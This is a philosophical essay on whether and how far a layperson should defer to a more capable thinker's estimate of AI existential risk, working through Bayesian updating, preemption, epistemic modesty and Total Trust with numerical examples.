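# Whether to Trust a More Capable Thinker About AI Risk When You Cannot Predict the Argument

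## The problem and the basic ideas needed to state it

Epistemic deference means giving another person's opinion more weight than one's own because that person is in a better position to be right. Patients defer to doctors, and most people who accept the theory of relativity have never worked through its mathematics. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) traces the worry about deference to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The worry is acute in the debate over advanced AI because some of the people who have thought longest about the subject expect disaster, informed estimates differ widely, and most listeners cannot judge the reasoning for themselves.

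A layperson puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects) at 10%. Her adviser, who she knows is more capable than she is on such questions, tells her that AI will probably cause one. She cannot guess what argument led him to that conclusion. Should she change her estimate, and if so, by how much?

On the definition in Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the layperson counts an adviser as abler than herself on a question if, before thinking it through, she believes he is more than 50% likely to be right should the two of them disagree. This rating varies by subject. The same person can be her equal in arithmetic and a poor guide to the ethics of euthanasia, so a brilliant mathematician is not automatically abler than she is on the future of AI.

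This case arises in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise concern about AI risk. Yudkowsky has said publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones its makers intended, is virtually certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that he has probably spent more time on the subject than anyone else and that readers should take his view into account, but argues that they should be wary of deferring to him too much.

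### Three ways of not following an argument

The layperson may be cut off from the adviser's argument in three quite different ways, and people run them together.

The adviser may not have given the argument. Experts often state only their conclusion, as Goldman notes, or they give the full defence at a conference or in a journal that the layperson never sees, and a newspaper reports only a small part of it. This doesn't imply that the argument is beyond her, since she might understand it after asking a question or reading for a week.

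A layperson may also have the argument in front of her and be unable to check it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a layperson cannot determine whether it is true. She may not understand the vocabulary, or she may understand the statement and still have no way to check it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, finds both cases among his own beliefs. He cannot read the books and articles that support relativity physics. He can follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he is not competent to judge its methods. Much writing on AI risk resembles the voter study. For example, a layperson can understand the claim "A system that learns to score well may learn to want something its makers did not", but she cannot tell on her own how often it holds.

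In the remaining situation, she has checked each step of the argument and found nothing wrong, but she doubts that she would have noticed a flaw. A false proof from school algebra shows how this can happen. Let a equal b. Multiply both sides by a, subtract b² from both, factorise, cancel the common factor a − b, and the result is 2 = 1. A pupil who doesn't realise that cancelling a − b means dividing by zero, which is not allowed, will accept every line. The absurd result at least shows the pupil that something went wrong, but a flawed argument about the future of AI may reach a conclusion that isn't obviously false. One handicap Goldman lists for laypeople is not knowing most of the "defeaters", the facts and counterarguments that would undercut an expert's case. Small doubts also add up. If she is 95% sure of each of ten independent steps, she should be only about 60% sure that all ten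 hold (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

"Ask him for the argument" is therefore good advice for a layperson who has not heard it. Once she has heard it, she may be unable to check it, or she may not trust her own checking. In either case, asking again will not help, but information about the reasoner might. In Elga's example, two friends get different answers to the same multiplication problem. The useful facts are how much scratch paper and coffee each friend had, and whether the problem requires carrying many 1s, which one of them tends to forget to do.

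Hardwig thinks that a layperson's belief can be rational even when she could not do the inquiry herself, cannot assess the results and perhaps cannot understand them. She needs only good reasons to believe that her adviser has good reasons. Otherwise, he argues, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. This seems right, but it leaves open how confident she should be, and probability theory is the better tool for answering that.

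### What the adviser's word is worth

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The layperson's credence in catastrophe is 0.1. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing another is true. The probability of H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with mortality figures. A randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.9% chance of dying that year. Given that the person was 75 or older, the chance was 8.2%.

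The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use it, turn the credence into odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the evidence is the adviser's statement. Suppose the probability that he warns of catastrophe is 0.9 if it is coming and 0.3 if it is not. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. Her 10% credence is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a credence of 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 situations like hers, catastrophe is coming in 100, and the adviser warns of it in 90 of those. It is not coming in the other 900, and he warns of it in 270 of those. So 90 of his 360 warnings, or a quarter, are correct.

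This calculation does not use his reasons. Yudkowsky's (2016) *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses the same two figures for a medical test, which comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. With one sick patient for every four healthy ones, a positive result raises the chance of illness from 20% to about 43%. The patient needs to know how often the test comes back positive for the sick and for the healthy, but she does not need to have foreseen the chemistry or to understand it afterwards. Goldman treats an expert's belief the same way, as evidence whose strength is the ratio of two likelihoods. If anything, foreseeing the expert's argument would reduce the effect of his belief, since the layperson would already have included an argument she had thought of and weighed in her 10%.

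The ratio depends on how reliable the adviser is and whether he says what he thinks. The less candid adviser in the table announces catastrophe half the time whatever he believes, perhaps because alarm sells his books. The rest of the time he behaves like the adviser in the example.

| Adviser | Warns if true | Warns if false | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
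| Never misses a real danger | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% |
| Gives fewer false alarms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| Less candid | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Always warns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 10% |

False alarms matter far more here than misses, so a thinker's record of overconfident predictions is relevant. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* sets Yudkowsky's long study of the subject against a series of earlier predictions that look dramatic and overconfident. A habit of overconfident alarm raises the figure in the "warns if false" column, which is the chance that he would warn even if the danger were not real. Years of thought do not offset that unless they have cured the habit.

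*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) develops a fuller model along these lines, in which the weight of a verdict depends on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people rated how convincing they found a claim that an expert had backed, and their ratings broadly fitted the model. So ordinary listeners already do most of what the method requires, at least roughly.

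The ratio's weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate. Doctors can estimate a test's error rates by counting patients, but nobody has a set of past existential catastrophes and false alarms on which to score an adviser. The layperson has to take her 0.9 and 0.3 from the adviser's record on other questions and hope that they carry over. She has to judge his reliability herself before she can use the ratio.

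Hardwig would object to calling any of this evidence. He says the case for a claim is no stronger after a layperson discovers that her adviser has evidence for it than it was before. That is true from the adviser's side, since his speaking adds nothing to his own case. But on the Bayesian view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence is always relative to some person's credences, and the adviser's statement is new information relative to the layperson's.

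### Elga's experts and gurus

In the worked example, the layperson keeps her 10% as a starting point. She could instead adopt the adviser's credence outright. Elga uses the word "expert" only for someone whom a person treats this way: given that the expert's credence in a claim is x, hers is x too. For example, if the weather forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, hers is also 60%. She then defers both to the forecaster's information and to the forecaster's judgement in handling it. The principle called Reflection, in the form Elga discusses, tells people to treat their own future selves as experts in this sense.

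The two can come apart. Suppose, in Elga's example, that she has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, who knows nothing of this, puts rain at 5%. To copy the 5% would be silly. Yet she may still think the forecaster a far better judge of weather than she is, and in that case she should believe what the forecaster would believe after learning about the seeding. Someone whom she treats in this way is, in Elga's term, a guru. In symbols, with P for her credences, P′ for the adviser's and X for whatever she knows that the adviser does not:

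expert: P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

guru: P(H, given that the adviser has P′) = P′(H, given X)

In an AI case of the same form, the layperson works at an AI company and has seen a reassuring test result that the company has not published. The adviser, who has not seen it, says 60%. If she treats him as a guru, she adopts whatever figure he would give if he had seen the result. But she cannot reconstruct his reasoning, so she may struggle to work out how the result would change it, a difficulty that the weather example obscures. The obvious solution is to tell him the result, when she is free to.

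Elga thinks that complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announces that it will rain eggplants tomorrow, it is sensible to conclude that the forecaster has gone mad. Even a perfect adviser would not deserve absolute trust, because the layperson should not be certain of her own ability to pick good advisers. So the adviser on AI risk can be much more capable than the layperson without being an expert in Elga's strict sense.

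### Believing it, acting on it, looking into it

At 25%, the layperson still thinks catastrophe probably won't happen, but whether she should act depends on what she would give up and what loss she would prevent. Suppose a precaution means giving up 1 unit of value and would prevent a loss of 20. It is worth taking at any credence above 5%, so she should take it whether or not she listens to the adviser. If it means giving up 4 units, the threshold is 20%, so moving from 10% to 25% changes whether she should take it.

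People can also defer in action without deferring in belief. A junior engineer may follow the project leader's safety plan while privately thinking another plan is better, because the team needs a single plan. Someone can also accept the adviser's probability estimate but reject his recommendation, because skill at predicting what will happen does not make him a good judge of what she should give up to prevent it.

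Repeating the conclusion to others has to meet a different standard from believing it. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose competent colleague has told her that a patient has pancreatic cancer but had no time to tell her anything more. Lackey allows that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but denies that she is in a position to assert it flatly to the patient, as a specialist would, because she cannot answer any questions about it. A layperson who has taken her estimate of AI risk from someone else is in a similar position when she argues for it in public, and it would be better for her to say whose estimate it is.

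Investigating a claim requires much less confidence in it than believing it does. An afternoon's reading takes little effort, and it makes sense whenever it could change a decision that matters. That may be so even if the reader's credence in the claim has barely moved. Someone who thinks the adviser's conclusion is very likely false may therefore still be obliged to spend an afternoon reading about it.

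There are three competing views about what she should believe. Under preemption, which Lackey finds in Joseph Raz's and Linda Zagzebski's work on authority, she replaces her own reasons with the adviser's conclusion, and her 10% with his figure. Under the total-evidence view, which Lackey defends, she treats his word as one strong reason and weighs it together with her own, as in the step from 10% to 25%. Under the third view, she relies on her own judgement and stays at 10% until she has followed the argument herself. Hardwig finds this ideal in Kant's maxim to "think for oneself" and dismisses it as romantic.

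## The case for adopting the better thinker's conclusion outright

The idea of preemption comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's orders replace a citizen's own reasons for acting, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from orders to beliefs. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, divides the resulting view into two requirements. The layperson should adopt the adviser's belief, or his exact credence if he gives one, and she should base that belief only on the fact that he holds it. If he puts catastrophe at 60%, she moves from 10% to 60%, and if a friend asks why, she can only answer that the adviser thinks so. On Zagzebski's view, she can remember her old reasons but should no longer rely on them.

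Zagzebski's test is that a layperson should adopt an adviser's conclusion outright when she conscientiously judges that believing him is more likely to give her the truth than trying to work the matter out herself. An adviser who is wrong fairly often can still pass this test if she would do worse on her own.

### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument, which she takes from Raz, is about error rates. Suppose the adviser answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the layperson answers 70% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no likelier to get a question wrong when he does. Out of 100 questions, the results on average are:

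| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 63 | 27 |
| Adviser wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree on 34 questions (27 + 7). Each question has only two possible answers, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree, and the adviser is right in 27 of the 34 cases, or about 79%. If she always follows him, she scores 90. If she overrides him in a random half of their disagreements, she is right in 3.5 of those 17 cases on average and wrong in 13.5, so her score falls to 80. If she overrides him every time, her score returns to 70. Raz concludes that she can reach the adviser's level only by letting his judgement replace hers entirely. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that the same argument makes it tempting to defer to AI systems.

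She could do better than 90 if she knew which seven disagreements she was right about. Feeling sure is not enough, because she probably felt sure about many of the other 27 too. For an override to be right even half the time, she needs a sign that is nearly four times as common when she is right as when he is (27 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.9).

This is why a preemptionist doesn't mind that the adviser's argument is unpredictable. The calculation counts only whether his answers are right, so his 90% already includes the questions on which his reasoning would have surprised her. We would most expect him to have thought of something she hadn't on the 27 questions that he gets right and she gets wrong.

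It also shouldn't matter that the conclusion sounds absurd. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives several examples of correct expert judgements that most people find hard to believe. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let her switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people stay with their first door because the chances look equal. In another example, adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would lift it about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, although most people expect almost no gap.

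Someone who dismisses "AI will probably kill everyone" because it sounds mad is relying on the same kind of impression that leads most contestants in the Monty Hall problem to keep their first door. The comparison is limited, because anyone who doubts the Monty Hall answer can test it by playing the game a few hundred times, but a prediction of extinction can't be tested that way.

### Why replace her reasons at all?

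Given the adviser's track record, the layperson should adopt his answer, but on the figures above she should still use her own reasons to judge how confident to be in it. When the two agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%. When they disagree, he is right in 79%. If she replaced all her reasons with his word, she would be 90% confident either way, which is too low when they agree and too high when they don't.

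A preemptionist can reply that the errors are not independent. Suppose the layperson's thinking is a garbled copy of the adviser's. He has considered everything she has, and she reaches his answer three times out of four, whether he is right or wrong. She is still right 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7). But he is right 90% of the time whether or not she agrees with him, so her opinion adds nothing to his, and preemption gives the right credence.

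Grundmann thinks the ordinary case is like this one. He imagines a pupil, Sara, whose teacher tells her that, according to Einstein, it is not true that two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience counts against this. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and he was much better at judging its worth as evidence. If Sara adjusts his verdict to account for her own experience, her credence will differ at least slightly from his, and the difference will probably be a mistake. She may have counted the same evidence twice, used evidence that Einstein knew to be irrelevant, or weighed it badly. So she should leave her own experience out.

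Einstein's judgement is what epistemologists call an undercutting defeater, a fact that shows a piece of evidence to be unusable without being evidence for the opposite. If some widgets look red but a trustworthy colleague says they are under a red light, looking again will not help you tell whether they are red. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, apply the same idea to authorities in general. They claim that an authority's belief is a sign that someone has evaluated the layperson's own evidence better than she did. She doesn't need to know how he evaluated it, because Grundmann says it is enough that she knows, in general, how experts treat evidence.

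He attaches three conditions. The layperson must have no reason to think that she holds evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on matters outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. He considers exceptions unusual, which is plausible for relativity but much less so for AI risk. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on computer science, but also on what companies, governments and voters will do, and few advisers are experts on all of it. When well-informed people have read the same papers and still give very different estimates, the evidence may allow more than one rational answer.

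Grundmann also concedes, awkwardly for his own position, that if 1,000 laypeople, each only slightly better than chance, independently got the same result in a calculation, they would outweigh one expert who is right 90% of the time. They could not do so if each answer counted for nothing. A layperson's own answer, if she reached it independently, must therefore count for something too, though usually not much.

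Arnon Keren offers a different argument, based on trust. When the adviser tells the layperson something, he invites her to trust him, and trusting him means lowering her guard. If she kept weighing her own reasons, she would still be guarding against his being wrong. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren has not shown that it is rational to trust anyone that completely. This seems right, since a patient can trust her surgeon and still check that he has marked the correct knee.

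### Epistemic modesty

A similar view, epistemic modesty, is popular outside academic philosophy. Gregory Lewis defends a strong form of it in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among her epistemic peers, who are as well placed as she is to judge the question, and her epistemic superiors, who are better placed. In his view, her own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's.

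Lewis starts with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have discussed everything relevant to whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows only these numbers and that the two are equally good judges should settle on 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right credence can't depend on which of them one happens to be. If Adam then moved back up a little because he finds the shape of the leaves so convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they are already part of his 0.8.

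Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If people's guesses are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. But Lewis thinks a layperson should not average her own judgment with an expert's. He compares her judgment to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Once she has read the atomic clock, the sundial adds effectively nothing.

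His practical rule is to find the group best qualified to answer the question, believe its answer if its members converge on one, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He applies this to a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must put low-paid workers out of work. The student then finds a poll in which 38 economists divide fairly evenly on whether it does. All of them know the introductory argument, so those who reject its conclusion presumably know something the student doesn't. People who think they have refuted worries about AI with a single point ("we could just switch it off") are often in the student's position, because an adviser who has spent years on the subject has already heard that point.

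Preemption and modesty can lead the layperson to different answers about AI risk. If she preempts, she takes the adviser's 60%. If she follows Lewis, she treats the adviser as one member of a qualified group whose estimates differ widely, and she should end up unsure. She would adopt his conclusion outright only if the group shared it or if he was far more capable than the rest. Grundmann's version of preemption has a similar exception, which lets a layperson reject an expert's judgement when she knows most other experts in the field reject it. So neither view offers much support for following a lone adviser who is far more alarmed than his equally qualified colleagues.

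Modesty also seems to undermine itself. Lewis admits that few epistemologists accept a view as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. He responds by exempting modesty from its own rule. He calls this inelegant, but points out that other theories have similar problems when applied to themselves. This response is weak, because how to form beliefs is a hard question on which most experts disagree with him. If he may trust his own judgement there, he needs to explain why the layperson may not trust hers about AI.

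### Objections to preemption

An obvious objection is that the adviser may have missed something. Jäger retells a story by the logician J. M. Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation Bocheński decided to cross point A at 9,500 feet and continue to B. "Nonsense!" said the instructor, who told him to fly at 5,500 feet and go through C and D instead. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor left without answering. Bocheński did as he was told, though his own reasons seem to have been good and he could not know whether the instructor had considered them.

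Constantin and Grundmann reply with the case of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say she may use what she saw because her method is as good as the astronomer's on this question, which puts it outside his authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose his authority over her if she had seen the comet, and it would be odd for him to lose it by being right.

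A simpler reply is that, under Grundmann's first condition, the adviser's word replaces only the reasons that the layperson may assume the adviser has considered. The AI company employee with an unpublished test result can therefore keep using it. On Lewis's view, she should estimate what the experts would think if they knew about the result, then discount that estimate somewhat, because most people who believe they have decisive private evidence are mistaken. Then she should show the result to the experts and see whether they change their minds.

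This reply works, but it makes the rule narrower and harder to apply. The layperson has to judge which of her reasons the adviser has already taken into account, and she can't reconstruct his argument. The argument's unpredictability therefore matters here, at least until she can ask him. Hexsel also narrows the rule in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defending a version that permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. Hauswald argues in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* that some weakened versions still can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority.

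Lackey objects that preemption traps people in corrupt communities. Someone raised among white supremacists will choose white supremacists as her authorities, and will sincerely judge that believing them is her best route to the truth. If her beliefs about race then rest only on their word, she has no other grounds for correcting those beliefs. Jäger replies that such people are not authorities, because an authority must actually be better placed to know. This defends the definition of an authority, but he admits that it doesn't help someone who has chosen badly.

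Grundmann's reply is more useful. In his version, expert testimony displaces only reasons within the expert's own field. The layperson can still notice that other experts disagree, that the adviser contradicts himself, or that his claim conflicts with what another discipline has established. Grundmann tests this on eight absurd-sounding judgements, including a forecast that it will rain potatoes, and finds that a layperson could reject six of them. The other two are a doctor's prescription of 4,000 pills an hour for life and a pastor's teaching that women are morally inferior to men. A layperson could normally point to other experts who disagree with these, but not in a community cut off from outside information. Grundmann accepts that a layperson there should believe the doctor and the pastor, because rational beliefs can be false.

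This is hard to accept, because a woman in the pastor's community may have noticed that the women she knows behave no worse than the men. That is a good reason to doubt him, but under Grundmann's rule she may not use it unless she has some reason to think he has overlooked it. So Lackey's objection succeeds for closed communities. It has less force for AI risk, where the disagreement is public. Even someone who first heard about the subject from one thinker's close-knit admirers can easily find qualified people who think that thinker is wrong.

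The remaining objection is that preemption requires the layperson to give up her own grounds and her understanding. Jäger asks why, if she already has a good reason for a belief, she should stop basing the belief on it merely because an authority agrees with her. He reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that if the layperson's reason and the authority's word each support the claim, and neither makes the other less likely, the two together can make the claim more probable than his word alone. Grundmann answers that relying on the expert is safer even then, since the layperson may have reached the right answer by luck. But that is a reason to give her own grounds little weight, not to ignore them. Dormandy is right when the layperson's grounds are independent of the authority's, as the rise from 90% to 95% shows, but the preemptionist is right when the authority has already counted them.

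As for understanding, Jäger observes that good teachers want pupils to see where they went wrong and why, not just to swap their reasons for the teacher's opinion. Socrates, who claimed to know very little, could improve people's grasp of a subject by rearranging the reasons they had. Grundmann replies that the layperson can adopt the expert's conclusion first, then practise the reasoning without relying on it. Once her reasoning regularly reaches the expert's answers, she counts as an expert too and no longer needs to rely on his word. This is a good reply, because wanting to understand why AI might be dangerous is a reason to keep studying, and she can do that whether she puts the risk at 60% or 10%.

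### What the argument takes for granted

Raz's argument assumes the adviser is known to be right more often than the layperson on questions of this kind. The example stipulates that he is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that she thinks his skill is as likely as not to carry over to AI risk. If it does, he is right 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, he is right 50% of the time. His expected accuracy is then 70%, the same as hers. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the argument no longer gives her a reason to follow him.

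The same doubt applies to the layperson. Her 70% may come from questions about everyday life, and she may do no better than chance on the future of AI. In that case her opinion carries no information, and preemption is right for her even if the adviser is only slightly better than chance.

His record also has to cover announcements like this one. If he gives the right answer 90% of the time when the truth is yes and 90% of the time when it is no, he is like the adviser with fewer false alarms in the earlier table, whose warning raised her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to only 50%. To be 90% confident, she would need to know that nine out of ten of his announcements of catastrophe are true, which is a much stronger claim. A high score on ordinary questions doesn't show that he has allowed for how rare catastrophes are, although he may have, and a preemptionist will say that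 a good adviser does.

A layperson would still need a way to establish any of this, and people who have studied the same record can disagree about it. In the comments on Lewis's essay, one reader credits Yudkowsky and his circle with a "really strong epistemic track record" and takes this as evidence against modesty. Lewis considers the same record "highly adverse" to their habit of overruling experts. He credits them with one big success, AI, and little else. He and the reader could agree on every step of Raz's argument and still disagree about whether to adopt Yudkowsky's conclusion.

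## The case for deferring while keeping your own evidence

If a layperson adopts the adviser's figure outright, she stops using what she already knew, but if she keeps her own figure, she ignores what he has told her. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the same problem for anyone who gets evidence that her reasoning may be faulty. Whether she changes her view or keeps it, she seems to ignore part of her total evidence. Defenders of the total-evidence view think the layperson can avoid both mistakes by weighing all her evidence, including the adviser's opinion.

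### The total-evidence view

The view comes from a debate about how peers should respond when they disagree. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) argues against the equal weight view, on which peers should meet halfway, as Lewis recommends for Adam and Beatrice. Kelly thinks the view is false, though he admits that it looks obviously right when two spectators disagree about which horse won a very close race, or when two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees.

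One of Kelly's objections to the equal weight view concerns small differences. Suppose two people share the same evidence, one has a credence of 0.7, the other's is slightly lower, and each accepts that the other's is reasonable. The view requires both to move, and Kelly sees no reason why they should. A defender can reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, so at least one of them is mistaken. Kelly thinks this is too strict, and most people who work with probabilities would agree. His objection supports a layperson at 10% in keeping her estimate when she meets an equally thoughtful person at 12%, but not when she meets an adviser at 60%, unless she thinks both figures are reasonable readings of the same evidence.

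In the abstract of the 2010 edition of the chapter, Kelly argues instead that what people may justifiably believe after a disagreement depends on what their total evidence supports. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, a reply to Kelly, explains that on this view, if some of the evidence held by two equally able peers supports one of them more than the other, that peer should give his own opinion extra weight. For example, if one of two jurors has misread a fingerprint report, the report still counts against his verdict after the two have compared verdicts.

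This is little comfort to a layperson who disagrees with a more capable adviser. She can't tell by introspection which of them has misread the evidence, and she thinks it is more likely to be her.

Lackey, Jäger and Dormandy all let a layperson keep using her own reasons when the other person is an authority and not a peer. Her opinion then usually affects how confident she should be, but not which answer she should give. In the earlier example, his "yes" multiplies even odds by 9, which gives a credence of 90%. Her "no" divides those odds by 7/3, which lowers the credence to 79%, so "yes" is still the better answer.

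Evidence he lacks can also change the answer. If the AI company employee has an unpublished test result that is 20 times more likely when the answer is "no" than when it is "yes", her odds in favour of "yes" fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20. Her credence in "yes" is then about 31%, so she should disagree with him.

The principle "believe what your total evidence supports" is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify what deferring to someone consists in. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties a person still has towards someone better placed to know, if preemption is false. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) address a closely related question by describing mathematically how your credences must relate to an expert's for you to count as deferring to her.

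### Experts who doubt themselves

The most natural rule is Reflection: supposing that an expert has certain credences, you adopt exactly those credences. Elga discussed it as a rule about one's future self, but Dorst and colleagues use the name for a rule about any expert. Many experts pose a problem for this rule because they are modest, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions deserve deference.

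Suppose the layperson wants to follow whichever of two researchers, Ben and Carla, is the better judge of AI risk, but she doesn't know which of them that is. Ben is 80% sure that he is the better judge. Reflection requires her to adopt all of Ben's credences on the supposition that he is the better judge, including his 80% credence that he is. But on that supposition, the probability that he is the better judge must be 100%. She can't assign both probabilities, so she can't follow Reflection.

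The same contradiction arises with every modest expert. Reflection is consistent only if the layperson is certain that the expert has no such doubts, so under Reflection she could not defer to anyone who might have them. That can't be right, because a careful researcher's doubts are no reason to stop listening to him.

The problem also affects what the layperson should think about AI. Suppose Ben would put the probability of catastrophe at 70% if he were sure that he was the better judge, and at 20% if he learned that Carla was. He is 80% confident that he is the better judge, so his actual credence is 60% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%). If the layperson is supposing that Ben is the better judge, she should adopt 70% rather than his 60%, because he lowered his credence to allow for the possibility that he isn't.

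New Reflection fixes this. It tells her to suppose that the expert has certain credences, and to adopt the credences he would have if he learned that those were the expert's. It resembles Elga's treatment of gurus. In the same symbols, with P for her credences and P′ for the expert's:

New Reflection: P(H, given that the expert has P′) = P′(H, given that the expert has P′)

### An expert who is always wrong

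New Reflection permits deference to modest experts, but it also permits deference to people whom nobody should follow. Dorst and colleagues demonstrate this with an example that has only two possibilities. Here they are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and the layperson is undecided between them:

| | If catastrophe is coming | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's credence in catastrophe | 20% | 80% |
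| Layperson's credence in catastrophe | 50% | 50% |

Whatever the truth is, this "expert" favors the wrong answer, and the layperson knows it. Yet her credences obey New Reflection. The expert's credence in catastrophe is 20% only if catastrophe is coming, so she is certain of catastrophe on the supposition that his credence is 20%. The expert also knows how the table works, so he too would become certain of catastrophe if he learned that his own credence was 20%. Their opinions match given this information, which is all that New Reflection requires.

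Now suppose she can bet on either outcome, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. She should not let the expert choose, because he always picks the wrong side and she would lose 1. If she chooses for herself, she breaks even on average.

Real advisers are rarely this perverse, and the paper grants that the pattern may be impossible for some kinds of expert. But a theory of deference should explain why she shouldn't defer to such a person, and New Reflection doesn't. The example also shows that someone can be very informative without deserving deference, since she could learn the truth from this expert by asking his opinion and believing the opposite.

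*Evidence*, an earlier paper about people who are unsure what their own evidence supports, also argues that Reflection is too strong and New Reflection is too weak. It proposes a principle called Trust, which Dorst and colleagues strengthen.

### Total Trust

The strengthened principle, Total Trust, is about estimates of quantities, such as the number of people a disease will kill or the return on an investment. If you learn that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at or above some number, your own estimate should then be at or above that number too:

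your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t

This must hold for every quantity X and every number t. It follows that if the expert's estimate is at or below some number, yours should be too. The condition also covers claims, because a claim can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the estimate of that quantity is the credence in the claim. So if the layperson totally trusts her adviser and learns that he is at least 60% confident of catastrophe, she should be at least 60% confident too.

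The rule allows for modest experts because it says "at least". A modest expert may not know that his own credence is at least 60%. Learning this should only make him more confident, so she can safely raise her own credence along with his. In Ben's case, she could end up at 70% without breaking the rule. The expert who is always wrong fails the test, because if she learned that his credence in catastrophe was at least 80%, she would be certain that no catastrophe was coming.

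The layperson's question is whether a catastrophe will happen, but trust in an expert has to cover quantities as well as individual claims. Dorst had conjectured that it was enough to trust the expert about individual claims, including claims of the form "if this happens, that will too", but two of his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. In the version below, the three possible outcomes are that AI goes well, makes little difference or goes badly. A government is considering a subsidy that would be worth 29, −3 or −13 in the three cases.

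| Whose credences | Goes well | Little difference | Goes badly | Expected value of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Adviser, if AI will go well | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Adviser, if it will make little difference | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Adviser, if it will go badly | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

On any single claim, the layperson would defer to this adviser at any threshold. But she knows he will recommend the subsidy whatever the truth is, and by her own figures it loses money. So she trusts him on each claim but would not let him decide. Total Trust rules this out because the value of the subsidy is itself a quantity, and his estimate of it is certain to be at least 0.3, while hers is below zero.

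### Better decisions and better estimates

The main result in *Deference Done Better* is that you have Total Trust in an expert exactly when, for any decision you might face, you would expect to do at least as well by letting her credences settle it as by using your own. The paper compares this to giving her power of attorney. She must choose by your values, so you defer only to her judgement of what is likely to happen.

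A layperson who doesn't totally trust an adviser may expect to do worse by letting him decide for her. Suppose his estimate of an investment's return is either above 10 or below 9. If she learned that it was above 10, she would expect a return of only 8, so she doesn't totally trust him. If he chooses for her between the investment and a guaranteed 9, he will invest when his estimate is above 10, even though she expects only 8 in those cases, and take the 9 otherwise. By her own estimate, she would do better to take the 9 every time. Dorst and colleagues prove that such a decision exists whenever Total Trust fails, and only then. They also prove that if she plans to switch to his credences without totally trusting him, someone could offer her one set of bets before the switch and another after it that together guarantee she loses money.

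Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable here if giving your honest estimate is the way to get a good score. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of 0.8 in a true claim scores 0.04, and lower scores are better.

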